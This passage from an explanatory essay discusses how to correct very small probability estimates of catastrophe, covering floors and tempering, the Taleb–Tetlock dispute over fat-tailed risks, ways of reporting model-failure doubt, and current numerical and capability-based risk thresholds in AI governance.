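| Know the true risks | 10 | $10.9 million |

The floor and the uncorrected estimates do about equally badly. The floor would do much better than the uncorrected estimates if 20 systems were dangerous, and much worse if only five were. Finding out which ten systems are dangerous would save about $89 million, so investigation would be worth up to about $890,000 per system.

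A correction can do better than the floor if the estimates contain some information about which systems are dangerous. Suppose the ten dangerous systems have estimates of 1 in 20,000, which is still 20 times too low. All 100 systems pass uncorrected and fail with the floor. Tempering with T = 1.2 raises the estimates to about 1 in 3,800 for the ten dangerous systems and 1 in 100,000 for the rest, so only the dangerous ones fail. With T = 2, the estimates rise to about 1 in 140 and 1 in 1,000, and all 100 systems fail.

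For a single pass-or-fail decision, a correction that preserves the ranking has the same effect as a stricter limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, tempering with T = 1.2 fails the same systems as applying a limit of about 1 in 63,000 to the raw estimates. Under the same 1 in 10,000 limit, uniform mixing with ε = 0.01% is equivalent to a limit of 1 in 20,000 on the raw estimates, and with ε = 0.02% or more, no system can pass.

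### Caution in the probability or in the threshold

If a stricter threshold can give the same protection, there is a case for leaving the probabilities alone. This view assumes that a probability describes the world, while a threshold describes what people are willing to accept. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers assign probabilities to analysts and thresholds to policymakers.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests a test for whether people let their preferences affect their factual judgments. The test presents a $10 billion-a-year asteroid monitoring system once as an existing programme and once as a new proposal. If a team only wants to save as many lives as possible, its answer should be the same both times. If it favours the existing programme, a preference for the status quo has influenced what should be a factual judgment.

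A second premise is that many people use the same estimate for different purposes. Karger and colleagues want to rank policies by how much each lowers the probability of disaster per dollar. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 removes 100 times as much risk as halving one of 1 in 100,000, but a floor of 0.5% would hide that difference by raising both estimates to 0.5%.

Hidden caution can also accumulate. If an engineer, her manager and a regulator each multiply an estimate by ten to be safe, one in a million becomes one in a thousand, possibly without any of them knowing what the others did.

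The other side replies that the raw number was never the forecaster's full probability of a catastrophe, because it left out the chance that the analysis is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula includes that chance. Raising an estimate for this reason completes the calculation, which the first side can accept. The two sides disagree about corrections that go further than the forecaster's own doubts. A good test is whether she would bet at the corrected number.

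A stricter limit is also a poor remedy for bad models, because it applies equally to good ones. Doubt about one analysis should affect the estimate from that analysis. If a regulator lowered the limit to 1 in 10 million because many risk models are unreliable, it would also reject a system that had completed three million realistic trials without an accident, which is strong evidence that the risk is below 1 in a million.

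The second side's other premise, that readers treat a bare tiny number as certain, is only partly right. Karger and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question drew attention to them, and otherwise underweighted or ignored them. Raising the number might therefore help readers who neglect the risk but further alarm those who already overweight it. It would be better to tell readers how reliable the number is.

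Doubt about the analysis should be included in the probability, and a special aversion to catastrophe should be included in the loss or the threshold. A society that considers one accident with a million deaths worse than a million accidents with one death each can increase L, the loss assigned to the large accident.

### Taleb and Tetlock on rare extremes

The cost–loss rule assumes that L is known. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, argues that L isn't known for the most dangerous risks. He and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research programme identified the superforecasters, wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), which distinguishes yes-or-no bets from exposures whose payoff can vary widely.

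Tetlock and Taleb never completed their paper. According to Karger and colleagues, one reason was that Tetlock didn't accept "anti-fragility", Taleb's proposal for coping with extreme shocks, as an alternative to estimating probabilities. Protecting institutions against every extreme risk is too expensive, so somebody has to set priorities, which requires probabilities.

The dispute became sharper during the COVID-19 pandemic. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade". Their objection is that the probability of passing a threshold says little about the harm beyond it. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put this into a formula. If P(x) is the probability that the harm exceeds x, the expected harm from events above a threshold K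 is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, from x = K to infinity

The first term is the probability multiplied by the threshold, K. The second accounts for harm beyond the threshold. If the tail probability falls in proportion to harm^(−α), with α above 1, the second term is K × P(K)/(α − 1).

Suppose two risks each have a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people. The first term is 10 expected deaths for both. If α is 3, the total is 15, and if α is 1.1, it is 110. If α is 1 or less, the total is infinite. Taleb and his co-authors put α for pandemics below 1. The world's population limits the deaths, but the total then depends mainly on that limit and the shape of the tail. A forecaster could know the 1% exactly and still have little idea of the expected harm.

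Small errors in a probability can correspond to large errors in the estimated size of a harm. If harms have a power-law tail with exponent α and a forecaster's tail probabilities are ten times too low, the level of harm she expects to be exceeded once in 1,000 cases is too small by a factor of 10^(1/α). This factor is about 2.2 when α is 3 and 100 when α is 1/2.

Past averages don't help much either. For a distribution with α of about 1.13, which follows the 80/20 rule, Taleb and colleagues (2020) report that it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. They conclude that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for precaution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane. They limit this argument to systemic risks that multiply, as infections do.

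Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that their tournaments were never meant to estimate tail probabilities. The questions concerned events with chances between about 10% and 90%, so that forecasters could quickly learn from the results. They also argued that precaution depends on unstated probabilities. Unless someone decides which disaster stories are too implausible to act on, anybody with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Restricting precaution to systemic risks, as Taleb does, leaves fewer stories to consider, but someone must still decide how implausible a story must be before we can ignore it.

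Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly the benefit fades. Judging by their own illustrative figures, the benefit would be modest even if it didn't fade. When forecasters set their alarms to catch half of all real events, superforecasters raise false alarms for 16% of non-events, and regular forecasters for 31%. An alarm from a superforecaster therefore multiplies the odds of the event by about 3.1. If the event's prior probability was 1 in 10,000, the alarm raises it to about 1 in 3,200, compared with 1 in 6,200 after a regular forecaster's alarm.

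The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities change decisions. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. In 2023, Taleb and his co-authors asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Under the cost–loss rule, the first change affects every precaution with a threshold between 1% and 10%, which probably includes many, while the second affects only those with thresholds between 15% and 17%.

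Taleb's argument is stronger for harms with no obvious upper limit, such as a self-spreading cyberattack, than for roughly fixed losses, such as the deletion of one company's database. Neither side has evidence that skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to one-in-a-million events.

Karger and colleagues propose some ways to narrow the gap. Forecasters would state how many deaths have a 1% or 0.1% chance of occurring, which captures a catastrophe's size as well as its probability. They would also practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, and tournaments would use log scores because the Brier score penalizes errors near zero too lightly.

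### Reporting the estimate and the doubt separately

A risk report can account for the possibility that its analysis is flawed and still show the original estimate. The table shows three ways to report an estimate of 1 in a million when the limit is 1 in 10,000.

| Form | What the report gives | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate plus chance of model failure | 1 in a million if the analysis is right, a 5% chance that it is wrong, and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong | About 1 in 20,000, so the system passes |
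| Interval | 1 in a million to about 5% | No verdict |
| Correction for this class of question | 1 in a million, tempered with T = 1.2 to 1 in 100,000 | The system passes |

The first form is the most useful because readers can replace the parts they disagree with. A reader who puts the chance of a flawed analysis at 20% instead of 5% gets about 1 in 5,000, and the system does not pass. The verdict changes at 9.9%, so readers who disagree about it need to settle whether the chance of a flawed analysis is above or below that figure. But the 5% and the 1 in 1,000 are also estimates, and an overconfident analyst may set both too low.

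A regulator who always used the upper end of the interval would reject any system with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flawed analysis, which is nearly all of them. The interval becomes useful if the developer can justify a limit on the risk after a failure. If that risk is at most 1 in 1,000, the upper end falls to about 1 in 20,000 and the system passes.

A separate correction for each class of question is the easiest to apply. Unlike a general floor, it treats estimates based on long experience differently from guesses about new technology. But it requires a record for each class. The report should still print the original estimate so that readers can undo the correction.

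### Current practice in AI risk assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples of industries with numerical limits on risk. In aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A floor of 0.5% on probability estimates would cause every nuclear plant to be rated unacceptable. Tests alone couldn't establish the aviation figure, since by the 3/n rule they would need three billion flight hours without such a failure.

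AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. When a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a complex cyberattack, the company must add safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 0% for expressing its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe involve debatable assumptions or great uncertainty, which is a reason companies are reluctant to state them. But whoever sets a capability threshold must still judge how probable a catastrophe is to decide that models below the threshold are safe enough, and nobody else can check that judgment if the probability isn't stated.

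The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. Companies that sign this voluntary code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". They must also define risk tiers in terms of what their models can do, and the code sets no numerical limit on risk.

It does require a safety margin, which companies must describe in a report to the EU's AI Office. The margin must account for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This adds caution to the decision without changing the estimate. A company that has already raised its estimate because similar assessments failed should say so, or it may count the same doubt twice.

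Quantitative risk models handle uncertainty about their inputs more explicitly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, human experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The method turns these answers into probability distributions and samples from them repeatedly to get a distribution for the total risk. Each sample uses one expert's answers throughout, which preserves disagreements between experts.

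These ranges don't allow for routes to disaster that the model omits. The standard remedy is a "leak" term, an extra probability for those routes, but the method sets it to zero for simplicity. If the modelled routes have a combined probability of 1 in a million and the leak is 1 in 10,000, the total is about 1 in 9,900, and the leak accounts for 99% of it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For one of them, it compared estimates from simulated and human experts. The two groups' probabilities were close on average, but the simulated experts predicted less total risk and expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. The comparison could not show whether their narrower ranges were calibrated. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

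Agreement between estimates doesn't show that they are accurate enough for rare catastrophes either. The methodology paper found that the simulated experts' estimates of AI's help to attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when based on two similar benchmarks. A difference of 3.6 points is small for a probability of 50%, but it is 360 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls high correlations between simulated and human experts promising, but a high correlation wouldn't reveal an error that all the estimates share.

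Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, deal with uncertainty by making strong claims only when they hold across the whole range of a key input. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. This assumes that cybercrime would otherwise cost $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with that baseline, so it could range from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Even the low end is far above their reference point of $1 billion, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

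The estimate for access limited to vetted users is below $1 billion at the central baseline, but near the top of the range it is within a factor of two of that amount. Anterola and colleagues therefore make no strong claim about this case. They give no figure for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin. Their other inputs are mostly their own judgments, and they haven't yet carried the uncertainty in all of them through the calculation.

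One proposed safety trigger uses a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A model needs extra safeguards if the lower confidence limit on its rate of completing the attack is above zero. With the exact confidence interval used, one success in ten trials is enough. But a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 60% chance of failing all ten and avoiding the trigger. After ten failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%, so a rule meant to catch dangerous models should use the upper bound as well.

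### Setting the strength of a correction

The EU code refers to the accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a way to set a correction. An assessor could collect past analyses of the same kind and count how many contained a mistake that overturned the conclusion. Suppose two out of 40 did, which is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 17%. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when an analysis fails, an estimate of 1 in a million becomes anything from 7 to 170 in a million. The limit of 100 in a million is inside that range, so 40 cases aren't enough to decide whether the system should pass. If the failure rate stayed at 5%, it would take about 150 cases to bring the top of the interval below 9.9%, the failure rate at which the corrected estimate reaches the limit.

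The failure rate is the right ε only if the forecaster mixes her estimate with the probability of catastrophe if her analysis has failed, here 1 in 1,000. If she uses uniform mixing, with 1/2 in place of that probability, setting ε to the 5% failure rate gives about 2.5%, some 500 times too high. To get the right answer with uniform mixing, she would need an ε of 2 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000.

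Collecting enough cases will take years. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each updated one risk report every six months, they would produce 150 reports in five years. Most would never be clearly shown to be right or wrong, because a system with a risk of 1 in 1,000 usually causes no accident. Independent reviewers could look for mistakes without waiting for accidents, but they would miss errors that they shared with the original analysts.

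Setting T requires a record of forecasts and outcomes. T is the log-odds of the forecast divided by the log-odds of the observed frequency. For the Space Shuttle's two losses in 135 flights, management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 gives

T = −11.5/−4.2 ≈ 2.7

The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 gives a T of about 1.1, so two groups in the same agency needed very different corrections to their estimates of the same risk. An assessor should keep separate records for each source and each class of question.

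Even a large record may leave T uncertain. Suppose an organization has made 5,000 independent forecasts of 1 in 10,000, and three of the events happened. The best estimate of T is 1.24, but the 95% interval for the expected number of events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a T between 1.02 and 1.45. The correction changes a new estimate of 1 in a million to 15 in a million, with a range from 1.4 to 73 in a million. A system would pass a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is above the whole range, but not a limit of 1 in 100,000, which falls inside it. This calculation also assumes that the same T applies at 1 in a million as at 1 in 10,000.
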